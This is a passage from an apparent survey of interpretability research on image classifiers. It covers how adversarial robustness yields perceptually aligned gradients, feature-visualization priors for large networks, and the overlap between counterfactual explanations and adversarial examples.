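| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

Even the network trained on changes of 1/255 had gradients that visibly matched the image, and large perturbations made cats look like dogs and trucks look like cars. It lost no accuracy on ordinary images. Aggarwal and colleagues present this as evidence that a network can have aligned gradients without being very robust, which is true by the usual standard of 8/255. But the network was much more robust to smaller changes than the ordinary network. Under attacks four times as large as those in its training, its accuracy was 34%, while the ordinary network's was almost zero. The result therefore shows that a little robustness is enough to produce aligned gradients.

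Another of their experiments used a measure that doesn't depend on people's impressions of a picture. They trained ResNet-50s to recognize bird species and used the networks to draw a box around each bird, although the training data didn't show where the birds were. With ordinary training, the box was acceptable for 60% of photographs. That share rose to 78% with the weakest adversarial training, then fell to 75% and 70% as the attacks used in training grew stronger. If locating the bird is a fair proxy for aligned gradients, the best amount of robustness is well below the maximum.

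### Training for aligned gradients

If robustness produces aligned gradients, aligned gradients might also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks to have them, without showing the networks any attacked images. For an image x and each class t, their method needs a target direction gₜ(x) in which the gradient should point. It then minimizes

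classification error + λ · Σₜ [ 1 − cos(∇fₜ(x), gₜ(x)) ]

where fₜ is the network's score for class t. The cosine is 1 when the gradient points exactly in the target direction, so the penalty concerns only the gradient's direction and not its size.

A simple choice for gₜ(x) is the difference between x and one arbitrary photograph of class t. Ganz and colleagues also took directions from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns how to change a noisy image to make it more likely. They computed how the model would change the image when given class t, and subtracted how it would change the image when given no class. The result should be a change that makes the image look more like class t.

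The resulting networks had visibly aligned gradients and were much more robust than ordinary ones. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using directions from the diffusion model. "Length" is the total size of an attack, as before, and "pixel" is the largest change to any one pixel.

| Training | Unaltered | Length 0.5 | Length 1 | Pixel 8/255 | Pixel 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
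| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned gradients | 78.6% | 55.4% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 1.9% |
| Adversarial, length 0.5 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 18.8% | 19.6% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, pixel 8/255 | 82.5% | 56.6% | 25.3% | 37.6% | 8.0% |

Even the crude method of pointing gradients toward a single photograph raised accuracy from zero to 46.6% under attacks of length 0.5. Increasing λ made the gradients look more aligned and the network more robust. On a small dataset of 5,000 training images, the method beat adversarial training by about 20 percentage points, both on unaltered images and under attacks of length 0.5.

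Ganz and colleagues measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. The high scores are therefore evidence that the training changed how the network responds to images, not merely how its gradients look. If the method had only made the gradients look attractive, they would mislead an attacker who relied on them without making the network any harder to fool. However, the ResNet-18 lost 15 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than it lost with adversarial training.

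### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation that covers all of these methods. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all combinations. A few directions of change from any photograph lead along this surface to other plausible photographs, but nearly all others lead off it.

Suppose u is a small random change and u_off is the part of it that leads off the manifold. A network f is off-manifold robust if u_off accounts for little of its response to u:

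ρ = average of [f(x + u_off) − f(x)]² / average of [f(x + u) − f(x)]²

A small ρ means that the network responds mainly to changes that produce other plausible images. For very small changes, f(x + u) − f(x) is close to the product ∇f(x) · u. If the noise is normally distributed and equally strong in every direction, the ratio becomes

ρ = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Being off-manifold robust is thus the same as having a gradient that mostly follows the surface of natural images. If images of 3,072 numbers varied naturally in only 20 directions, a gradient pointing in a random direction would have a ρ of about 0.99.

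Robust training doesn't distinguish between directions on and off the manifold, so it isn't obvious why it should lower ρ. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with the smoothness penalty, which splits into two parts:

λ‖∇f‖² = λ‖∇f_on‖² + λ‖∇f_off‖²

The network relies on the first part to tell real images apart, so reducing it lowers accuracy. Reducing the second part barely affects accuracy, because no training images lie in those directions. A moderate penalty therefore mostly removes the second, off-manifold part, and the remaining gradient looks like a natural change. A stronger penalty starts to remove the first part too. The network then stops responding even to differences between real objects, and in the extreme case labels every image "ship". Both its accuracy and the alignment of its gradients fall.

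Their experiments showed this rise and fall. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including adversarial training, randomized smoothing and a smoothness penalty, and gradually increased the strength of each. At first the networks became less sensitive to off-manifold noise, while their sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. Alignment peaked at an intermediate strength. Beyond that point, sensitivity to on-manifold noise fell and accuracy dropped steeply. Alignment also peaked at an intermediate strength in adversarially trained networks on a version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 pixel images.

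Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradients with those from a diffusion model using an automated measure of visual similarity, not human judgments. They also acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. Still, if recognizability rises with robustness and then falls, a single correlation can miss the pattern. This could help explain why Feather and colleagues found only a weak relationship between robustness and recognizable metamers among adversarially trained models.

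One part of the theory is hard to reconcile with the account based on non-robust features. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the best possible classifier would have gradients that highlight only what distinguishes the classes, and they assume that people would find these gradients meaningful. In the theoretical model of Tsipras and colleagues, the best possible classifier relies on faint features and isn't robust. The conclusions probably differ because the two groups define "best" differently. Srinivas and colleagues define the best classifier for a slightly noisy version of the data, and enough noise can hide a faint pattern. If faint patterns help predict the labels of real photographs, they also lie on the manifold, and removing them discards useful information.

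The theory also implies a limit on how informative gradients can be for broad tasks. When a network only has to tell cats from dogs, the background is irrelevant and a good gradient need not highlight it. With many diverse classes, the background often helps predict the class, so even the best classifier's gradient may cover the whole image, and a person learns little from it about what matters most.

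### What robustness costs

The loss of accuracy varies with the network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compare published ImageNet models with ordinary and adversarial training:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Under attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| Swin-B | 84.8% | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | 86.1% | 78.5% | 59.6% |

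The larger and newer networks lose less accuracy, about 8 points compared with 12, although they also had different training recipes. The robust Swin-L is more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. The trade-off is therefore between two versions of the same network, and robust networks can still become more accurate over time.

Robustness also drops quickly when attacks are longer than those used in training or of a different type. In Ganz and colleagues' experiment, a network trained against attacks of length 0.5 was right 61% of the time under attacks of that length, but only 19% of the time when the length doubled. Its accuracy was similarly low when the attack limited the change to each pixel instead of the total length. Readability extends much further. Tsipras and colleagues got recognizable objects at 40 times the length of their training attacks. Readability can extend further than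 robustness because a robust prediction has to stay the same after a change, whereas an optimized image only needs the gradient to keep pointing in a sensible direction as the prediction changes.

A network with clearer features can also require a person to consider more of them. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, illustrated their work with adversarially trained networks because visualizations of ordinary ones are often hard to parse. They replaced the last layer of a network, which normally combines thousands of features, with one that uses only a few dozen per class. When they then kept only the ten most heavily weighted features for each class, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72% to 70% for an ordinary network and from 60% to 46% for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network seems to spread each decision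 over more features.

People predict a network's decisions much better when those decisions depend on few features. Wong and colleagues showed people five randomly chosen features that a ResNet-50 used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and asked which of three photographs the network would most strongly assign to that class. People were right 63% of the time when the last layer used few features and 36% when it used all of them, compared with 33% for guessing. The underlying features were the same in both cases, so making each feature readable is not enough if a decision depends on too many of them.

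### Larger robust models

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with scale. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and varied the quality of the images. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

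loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E does not. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

They used these results to choose an efficient setup and trained a network that was right 74% of the time under AutoAttack, compared with 71% for the previous best. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level with the same methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics cards.

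The plateau may be due as much to the test as to the networks. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label the attacked images that fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that people would also label only about 90% of attacked images correctly. In about 10% of cases, the attack had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fit. One photograph labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to people.

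This is the best sign that alignment survives in larger robust models. Attacks on ordinary networks rarely change what people see, but here a change of at most 8/255 per pixel sometimes did. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, in which attacks made with robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks made with ordinary ones. However, the evidence is indirect because the scaling formula predicts robustness rather than readability. CIFAR-10 photographs are also only 32 pixels wide, so small changes can matter more than they would in a larger picture.

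A more pessimistic result comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident, which amounts to making feature visualizations of the class without a prior. They then estimated in how many directions the samples varied, using the variances λⱼ along the samples' main directions:

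dimension = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

This dimension equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and the number of values in the image if the variance is spread evenly over every direction. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while natural photographs of a class had about 10. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension. Such a network confidently assigns vastly more images to a class than people would.

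Training on far more data didn't close the gap. Salvatore and colleagues tested CLIP, which learns from a huge collection of captioned images. They sampled images that matched a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as strongly as real photographs typically match simple descriptions. The set of these images had a dimension above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. A string of random letters gave about the same dimension as a meaningful phrase. This CLIP model had ordinary training, so the result doesn't show what adversarial training would achieve at that scale.

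Among 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower dimensions. But even the most robust networks had dimensions far from those of the natural images, and only their samples for the few classes with the lowest dimensions began to resemble what people see.

These numbers probably exaggerate the difference between networks and people. Each search started from different random noise and stopped as soon as the network was confident, so a sample that needed little change still contained most of its initial noise. People also recognize a cat in a noisy photograph, so the set of images they would call cats is much larger than the set of natural cat photographs. The comparison between networks is more informative than the gap between networks and people. It favors robust training, but also shows that much improvement is still needed.

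### Adversarial training, robustness or scale?

The claim that adversarial training helps has the strongest support, because it holds for matched pairs of networks and people have tested it directly with metamers and feature visualizations. Smoothing, penalizing steep gradients and training directly for aligned gradients all produce similar effects.

Robustness therefore explains clear images better than exposure to attacks does, but only up to a point. A network produces clear images when it responds little to changes that people can't interpret but still responds to those that distinguish real objects. A robustness score reflects the first much more reliably than the second, so the most robust network doesn't necessarily produce the clearest images.

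None of these comparisons supports the claim that scale makes robust training unnecessary. CLIP's training data did not make the images it classifies confidently more natural, and the large ordinary transformers have gradients as noisy as those of older networks. Scale may instead make robust training more practical, since the larger robust transformers are both more accurate and more robust than the ResNet-50. The tests of those larger models measured accuracy, resistance to attack and the appearance of gradients, so it is still unknown whether people can also predict the models' behavior better from their optimized images.

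## Better image priors on large models: recovered meaning or added meaning?

Robust training makes a network's gradients readable by changing the network. Another approach constrains the search for an input instead, and it has produced recognizable images from large networks with ordinary training. If these images are good explanations, much of the noise from earlier methods came from the search. But a constraint strong enough to remove noise may also add recognizable content that has little to do with the network.

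### Why older priors fail on deeper networks

Nguyen and colleagues write the search as a repeated step that makes three changes to the image:

x ← x + ε₁ · ∂ log p(y | x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂ log p(x)/∂x + random noise

The ε₁ term changes the image x so that it activates unit y more than the other units in its layer. The ε₂ term makes the image more likely under a prior p(x), and the noise makes the results more varied. If ε₂ is zero, every image counts as equally likely, and the result usually looks like static.

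Many priors suppress fine detail. An image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Static has much more of its energy in the fine waves than a photograph does, so researchers blur the image between steps, penalize differences between neighboring pixels or, like Olah and colleagues, optimize the waves themselves and amplify the broad ones. Other priors shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that a pattern grows only if it still activates the unit afterward.

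The strongest priors are generative models, which learn from photographs what realistic images look like. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to turn 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, then searched over those numbers instead of pixels, which limited the search to images the network could produce.

The first two kinds work less well on deeper networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) notes that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, and that no number of them is enough for modern designs. The team used Olah's method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. Images from older networks such as VGG did not have this excess. Amplifying the broad waves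 makes them easier to change but doesn't limit the fine ones, so fine detail can still build up.

With transformers, the readability of the images also depends on which units are visualized. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) combined a smoothness penalty with random shifts, color changes and noise. They got mostly high-frequency patterns when they visualized the keys, queries and values, which a transformer uses to relate image patches. The same network's feed-forward layers gave readable images, from textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones.

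Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that this is because the feed-forward layer has 3,072 dimensions for each patch and the other parts have only 768, so the other parts must pack more concepts into each dimension. This fits the superposition account. The prior also can't be the only source of the readable images, since the same prior on the same network produced noise for other units. Ghiasi and colleagues made images for 38 transformer models, but they judged the images by eye.

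Tuning is less of a concern for this kind of prior. *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) uses random transformations that work with the same settings on many classifiers, including vision transformers.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. People rely more on phase than on magnitude to recognize objects. Fel and colleagues therefore designed MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), which fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

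x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves up into an image. The magnitudes r are fixed at their averages over ImageNet photographs, and the optimizer changes only the phases φ. So the image cannot have more energy in its fine waves than an average photograph, however long the search runs. MACO also needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

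Fel and colleagues tested whether the images had become less specific to one network by showing them to six other classifiers. The table gives the average share that these classifiers assigned to the intended class.

| Network used to make the images | Olah's method | MACO |
|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT (transformer) | 40% | 81% |
| ViT (transformer) | 40% | 64% |
| ResNet50V2 (convolutional) | 38% | 91% |

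The images also came closer to photographs of the same class on two other measures, but one of them, FID (a standard distance between sets of images), improved by only 2% to 8%.

The user study is more informative because it tested prediction. Its 174 participants chose which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a unit more, as in the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. Some first saw MACO images of the unit, others saw images made by Olah's method, and the rest saw none. The odds of a correct answer were 2 to 2.5 times as high with MACO as with no images, while Olah's images gave no significant benefit. *Sparks of Explainability* reports the same experiment.

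All the units in this study were output classes, such as peacock and hot dog. Someone who recognized a peacock in the reference images could pick the copy in which the peacock was easier to see, without learning anything specific to the network. In a pilot study with easier pairs, people who saw no reference images were right 83% of the time. No group in the experiment saw natural exemplars, so it doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap earlier experiments found between synthetic images and photographs.

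### Building an image from coarse and fine layers

A prior can also leave every image possible and only change which ones the search finds first. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, apply this idea to CLIP, which turns both images and text into lists of 512 numbers. They look for an image whose numbers point in nearly the same direction as those for a phrase. Instead of optimizing the pixels directly, they build the image from layers of every size from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels:

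image = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σ enlarge(Pᵣ) )

Pᵣ is the layer that is r pixels wide. The method enlarges every layer to full size, adds them up, and applies tanh to keep the result within the valid brightness range. The optimizer adjusts all the layers at once.

A simplified calculation shows why this steers the search away from noise. It uses a block of 8 × 8 pixels with two layers, the finest layer and a coarse one in which one pixel covers the whole block. If the gradient is g at every pixel in the block, the gradient for the coarse pixel is the sum, 64g. One step of size ε then changes each pixel in the block by 64εg through the coarse layer and εg through the finest, or 65εg in total. If the gradient instead alternates between g and −g from one pixel to the next, as in static, the sum is zero, so the coarse layer doesn't change and each pixel changes by only εg. Broad changes therefore grow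 65 times as fast as static, and more layers increase the difference.

Fort and Whitaker ran the search for only 100 steps, with random shifts and noise. Direct optimization of pixels gave adversarial-looking patterns. Adding the transformations and using three CLIP models at once gave some structure, and adding the layers gave coherent scenes, whose energy fell with frequency much as it does in photographs. They acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the method works, and that some CLIP models gave bad results for no obvious reason. (Other researchers have tested the layered construction on distilled training data.)

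These images are compatible with Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli's finding that the images CLIP matches to a phrase vary in more than 135,000 directions. Fort and Whitaker describe the images that match a phrase as a mixture of natural pictures and noise-like patterns. Direct Ascent Synthesis shows that CLIP's numbers contain enough information to lead a search to a recognizable volcano, but it doesn't show that a typical image CLIP matches to "volcano" looks like one.

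They also steered many of the images with extra phrases. They pushed the images away from "Optical Character Recognition" because CLIP otherwise tends to spell out the requested content in letters, and they pushed some toward phrases about computer graphics and lighting. This makes sense for producing attractive pictures, but removing the spelled-out words makes the images less informative as explanations of CLIP, because it hides a real property of the model.

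### Borrowing features from photographs

*VITAL* describes a method that goes further by using photographs of the right kind of object during the search. For an output class, it takes 50 photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, it takes the 50 photograph patches that activate the unit most. It then adjusts the image so that the network's earlier features take similar values to those they take for the photographs:

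minimize the sum over layers of ‖ sort(A(x)) − average of sort(A(x′)) ‖²

A(x) lists one feature's activations at all positions in the optimized image x, and A(x′) lists them for a reference photograph x′. Sorting the lists discards the positions, so the method matches how much of each feature appears but not where. An image crowded with repeated dog faces scores badly because it contains more of the face feature than photographs do.

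For units inside the network, the method also weights each feature by its relevance to the unit. This is meant to prevent a picture of a beak from including grass just because birds often stand on it.

In a study with 58 participants, people rated how well images matched a class name or a unit's reference photographs, and described other images in their own words. VITAL images did much better than MACO images on all three tasks. The differences were smaller in a second study, where 42 participants did a prediction task like the one in the MACO study. For nine units inside a ResNet50, people were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Olah's method. Making images much more recognizable may therefore only slightly improve people's ability to predict the network's behavior.

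Some recent methods use a diffusion model, as researchers also do for counterfactual images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* treats the explanation as a whole distribution of images, q, instead of one best image. This distribution should stay as close as possible to that of natural images, p, while its average activation reaches a chosen level. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

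where s(x) is the activation of the unit or feature and β sets how strongly it counts. If β is zero, q is simply the distribution of natural images, and a sample will look realistic but reveal nothing about the unit. If β is very large, the activation dominates and the samples can become unnatural. The paper applies this to features of DINOv3. Its argument is that methods such as MACO and VITAL add artifacts of their own, but its diffusion model is also a second trained network, which can add content too.

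### Does the prior supply the content?

Nguyen and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that with a powerful prior, it is unclear whether something visible in the image comes from the network, the prior or both. For example, bell pepper images made with weaker priors often show several scattered pieces instead of one whole pepper. This may be because the classifier learned only local features such as shiny green skin, or because it is hard to coordinate distant pixels during the search. A generator that draws whole peppers would make the image clearer but hide which explanation is right.

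They also found some evidence that the prior doesn't fully determine what the synthesized images look like. Their generator could draw blurry and cut-up images as well as realistic ones. When they synthesized videos for a network that recognizes activities, the frames seemed unrelated to one another. The network gave similar labels to real videos when they shuffled the frames, so the disorder in the synthetic videos reflected how the network worked.

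One way to check whether a prior adds meaning is to run the same search on a network with random weights. Any readable content in the result must come from the prior or the network's design, because the network has learned nothing. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes images made this way from a vision transformer, using Ghiasi's technique, to confirm that the patterns in its other images come from training. The check matters most for priors that use photographs or generative models, since they could produce something natural-looking from almost any network. The papers on MACO, VITAL and Direct Ascent Synthesis don't report it.

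Another check is how strongly the image activates the unit. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and noise from MACO, the activation of the class unit in FlexiViT rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images became less natural. The prior thus makes images look more natural but lowers their activation. For 90 units inside a ResNet50, *VITAL* compares synthetic images with the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. VITAL's images gave the higher activation in about 56% of comparisons, compared with 31% for a version of Olah's method and 26% for MACO. An image that activates a unit less than ordinary photographs do is weak evidence of what the unit responds to most.

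A high activation isn't enough to show that an image is meaningful, because adversarial patterns also produce high activations. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images for a model that predicts human brain activity from the features of a 40-layer vision transformer. Images optimized for a brain region that responds to faces produced about four times the predicted activity of a real photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent interpret this as a sign that the images are adversarial exaggerations rather than typical examples. Even so, the patterns in the images became larger and more complex across successive visual areas, consistent with the known organization of the brain.

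Researchers can also test whether other models recognize what the images show. If they do, that rules out noise that only one network responds to, but it doesn't show that the content came from the network under study. Other models would easily recognize a photograph of a dog, or a dog that came from the image generator rather than the network.

*VITAL* illustrates the difference with an experiment that added photographs of other classes to the references while keeping the ResNet50 the same. With 20 such photographs, the share of images that CLIP labelled correctly fell from 67% to 47%, while the ResNet50 still labelled 99.9% of them correctly. The reference photographs therefore supply much of what makes the images readable to another model, and this can't be seen from the ResNet50's own accuracy.

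The formula supports the same conclusion because, for an output class, the objective uses human-labelled photographs and the network's earlier features, but not the class unit itself. The image can therefore show what the class looks like without showing what the network uses to identify it. For one mushroom class, the image showed mainly the cap when the researchers weighted the features by relevance, and the whole mushroom when they did not. They left the weights out for most class images, and describe this choice as a trade-off between interpretability and faithfulness.

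Another check is to compare the network's internal activations for optimized and natural images. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph and exaggerates whatever activates a unit, while keeping the activations at an early layer close to those of the photograph. It doesn't need a robust network or a generative model. Conventional feature visualizations produced activations quite unlike those of natural images from the same class. The activations for the exaggerated photographs were closer, on average, to those for natural images of the class than the natural images' activations were to one another.

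In an experiment on units' less typical responses, people predicted a unit's behavior correctly 58.4% of the time with synthetic images, compared with 55.9% with natural exemplars and 50.3% with no explanation. Synthetic images rarely do better than photographs, and the advantage here was small. Some of the content also comes from the starting photograph. If the method exaggerates "school bus" in a picture of an iguana, parts of a bus appear, although nothing in the original activated that class. The paper therefore recommends masking the result so that only regions that mattered in the original remain visible.

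Researchers use these priors in applied work. *SALVE* (2025) uses smoothness penalties and random transformations to visualize sparse autoencoder features, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO as one step in explaining a classifier's decisions in words. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies feature visualization to a large model trained on tissue images, and warns that the results depend on the optimizer's settings and don't faithfully reconstruct how the model decides.

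### What the images show about model size

Most of these papers aim to show that a method works on a large network, and few compare networks of different sizes. *VITAL* allows a rough comparison because it uses CLIP to label images generated from each of five networks. The photographs column includes only photographs that the network itself classified correctly.

| Network | Parameters (approximate) | Photographs | MACO | VITAL |
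|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 8 million | 70.6% | 9.3% | 58.7% |
| ResNet50 | 26 million | 69.1% | 12.9% | 66.6% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 89 million | 65.7% | 7.2% | 63.5% |
| ViT-L-16 | 304 million | 64.8% | 3.9% | 68.2% |
| ViT-L-32 | 306 million | 65.8% | 17.5% | 56.0% |

Neither method's scores rise or fall steadily with model size. The two transformers are almost the same size and differ mainly in the size of their image patches, yet one scores highest and the other lowest under one method, and the order reverses under the other. Method and design details matter more here than the number of parameters. MACO's scores are far below those in its paper, which used different image sizes and classifiers, so results from a single implementation are not a reliable measure of a network.

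Zhu and Cangelosi used one method on four networks with 4.2 million to 86 million parameters and report that the images became more abstract and the optimization harder as the networks grew. Fel and colleagues likewise describe MACO images as more abstract for more complex models. Both groups judged abstractness by eye, and both moved from convolutional networks to transformers as the models got larger.

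Large networks with ordinary training can therefore give recognizable images, so scale does not inevitably lead to noise. The little evidence from prediction tasks is mixed on whether those images explain large networks as well as small ones. People did worst on the transformer even with MACO, but MACO also helped them where Olah's method gave no significant benefit. The second result makes it more likely that older priors caused part of the decline in the nine-model experiment.

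## Counterfactual images and their overlap with adversarial examples

A counterfactual image starts from a real photograph instead of noise, and it explains one decision rather than one unit. If a classifier labels a photograph "Egyptian cat", the counterfactual should show what would change the label to "Persian cat". Longer, fluffier fur would be a useful answer. With an ordinary classifier, though, optimizing the photograph for the new label usually produces changes that people can't see.

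### One problem with two names

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the search for a counterfactual as

minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where y′ is a class other than the one the classifier f assigns to the original image x. With straight-line distance as d, this is the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed to find adversarial perturbations. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* prefers a distance that favors changing only a few inputs, but this doesn't alter the form of the problem. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

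Yet the same calculation can give a refused loan applicant a clear explanation ("with an income of £45,000, you would have been offered a loan") but explain nothing to someone looking at a photograph. The paper that proposed counterfactual explanations gives two reasons. Research on adversarial examples used unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many pixels, and the altered images could not occur in reality. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a classifier, and although this change is sparse and visible, it still explains nothing. Adversarial images can also fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them, so they can occur in the real world.

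The earlier example with shape and speckle shows why a different distance may not help. If d favors changing as few measurements as possible, the best solution for the ordinary classifier is to change speckle alone, and people still can't see that change.

Browne and Swift argue that the meaning of the inputs is what matters. A loan applicant understands what income is, but nobody can make sense of the redness of one pixel. They therefore propose stating counterfactuals in terms of a network's hidden features. For example, an image labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if a neuron that detects hubcaps had been more active. This works only if researchers can find out what the neurons detect, a problem Browne and Swift consider far from solved.

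In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) replies that the two differ by definition, because only adversarial examples must be misclassified. A perfect classifier would have counterfactuals, such as a 3 altered until it really is a 9, but no adversarial examples. Freiesleben also points out that adversarial examples exist for meaningful inputs; for instance, a loan applicant might get approved by claiming to own two more pets. On this account, the search usually finds misclassified images because photographs of different classes are far apart. The nearest input with a different label therefore tends to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable on such inputs.

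This distinction determines what to call an image, but not whether the image explains anything. A classifier that labels an unsmiling face "smiling" because of its high cheekbones has made a mistake, and a picture that reveals the mistake is a very good explanation. Browne and Swift's account also has difficulty explaining why adversarial training makes the changes readable, since it leaves the pixels as meaningless as before.

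### Searching the pixels of a robust model

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, fix the size of the change and look for the image that makes the classifier most confident in the target class:

maximize p(y′ | x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

They avoid generative models because they want the classifier itself to have learned which changes are meaningful. In their example, an ordinary classifier immediately became very confident in the target class, but the only visible change was high-frequency noise. They therefore call robustness "a necessary requirement" for counterfactuals made by changing pixels directly.

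Their own training method, RATIO, adds a second kind of adversarial training, in which the classifier also sees perturbed images that belong to none of its classes and learns to stay uncertain about them. The attacks in the table have a length of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet, which has larger images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Under attack | Restricted ImageNet | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
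| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 94.0% | 65.0% | 95.5% | 36.7% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.5% | 43.0% |

Making the models robust lowered their accuracy only slightly on these datasets. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 81.5% to 74.4% with RATIO, and the counterfactuals were slightly worse too.

Counterfactuals from the robust models added pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. On CIFAR-10 these features appeared with changes of length 1 or less, and the researchers questioned whether robustness to larger changes is worth enforcing. RATIO and ordinary adversarial training gave similar counterfactuals for CIFAR-10 photographs. They differed when the search started from an image outside the known classes. In that case, the adversarially trained model became confident before any clear feature of the class appeared.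 So a readable image can still mislead people about how much evidence the model needs.

The researchers judged all these images by eye. Their results support the claim that a robust network is necessary only for a direct search that starts from one photograph. Akhtar and colleagues got recognizable patterns from non-robust networks, but they optimized one perturbation over many images, so the result doesn't explain a single decision.

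### Three ways to explain an ordinary model

Replacing a classifier with a robust one explains the replacement, not the original. More recent methods leave the classifier alone and use a diffusion model to keep the image natural. This isn't always enough. When Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, guided a diffusion model with the gradients of an ordinary Swin transformer, the photographs hardly changed. They added a robust helper, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and combined the two models' gradients by a method called cone projection:

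1. Add noise to the photograph, stopping halfway to pure noise, and then let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step.
2. At each step, estimate the clean image and compute two gradients for the target class: v from the classifier to be explained, and w from the robust helper.
3. Consider the cone of all directions within 30° of v. If w lies inside the cone, use w. Otherwise, use the direction on the edge of the cone that is closest to w.
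4. Shift the image in this direction, with a pull back toward the original photograph, and continue removing noise.

When w lies outside the cone, the new direction is

u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. If v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), for example, u is about (0.87, 0.5). Every direction in the cone is less than 90° from v, so a small enough step along it makes the original classifier more confident in the target class.

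Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, need no robust helper. Their method, ACE, runs a standard adversarial attack, but passes the image through a filter F before the classifier sees it:

minimize L(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

L measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label. F adds a little noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, which also removes most fine adversarial patterns. The attack can therefore succeed only through changes that survive the filter. ACE then finds the regions that changed most and restores the rest of the photograph.

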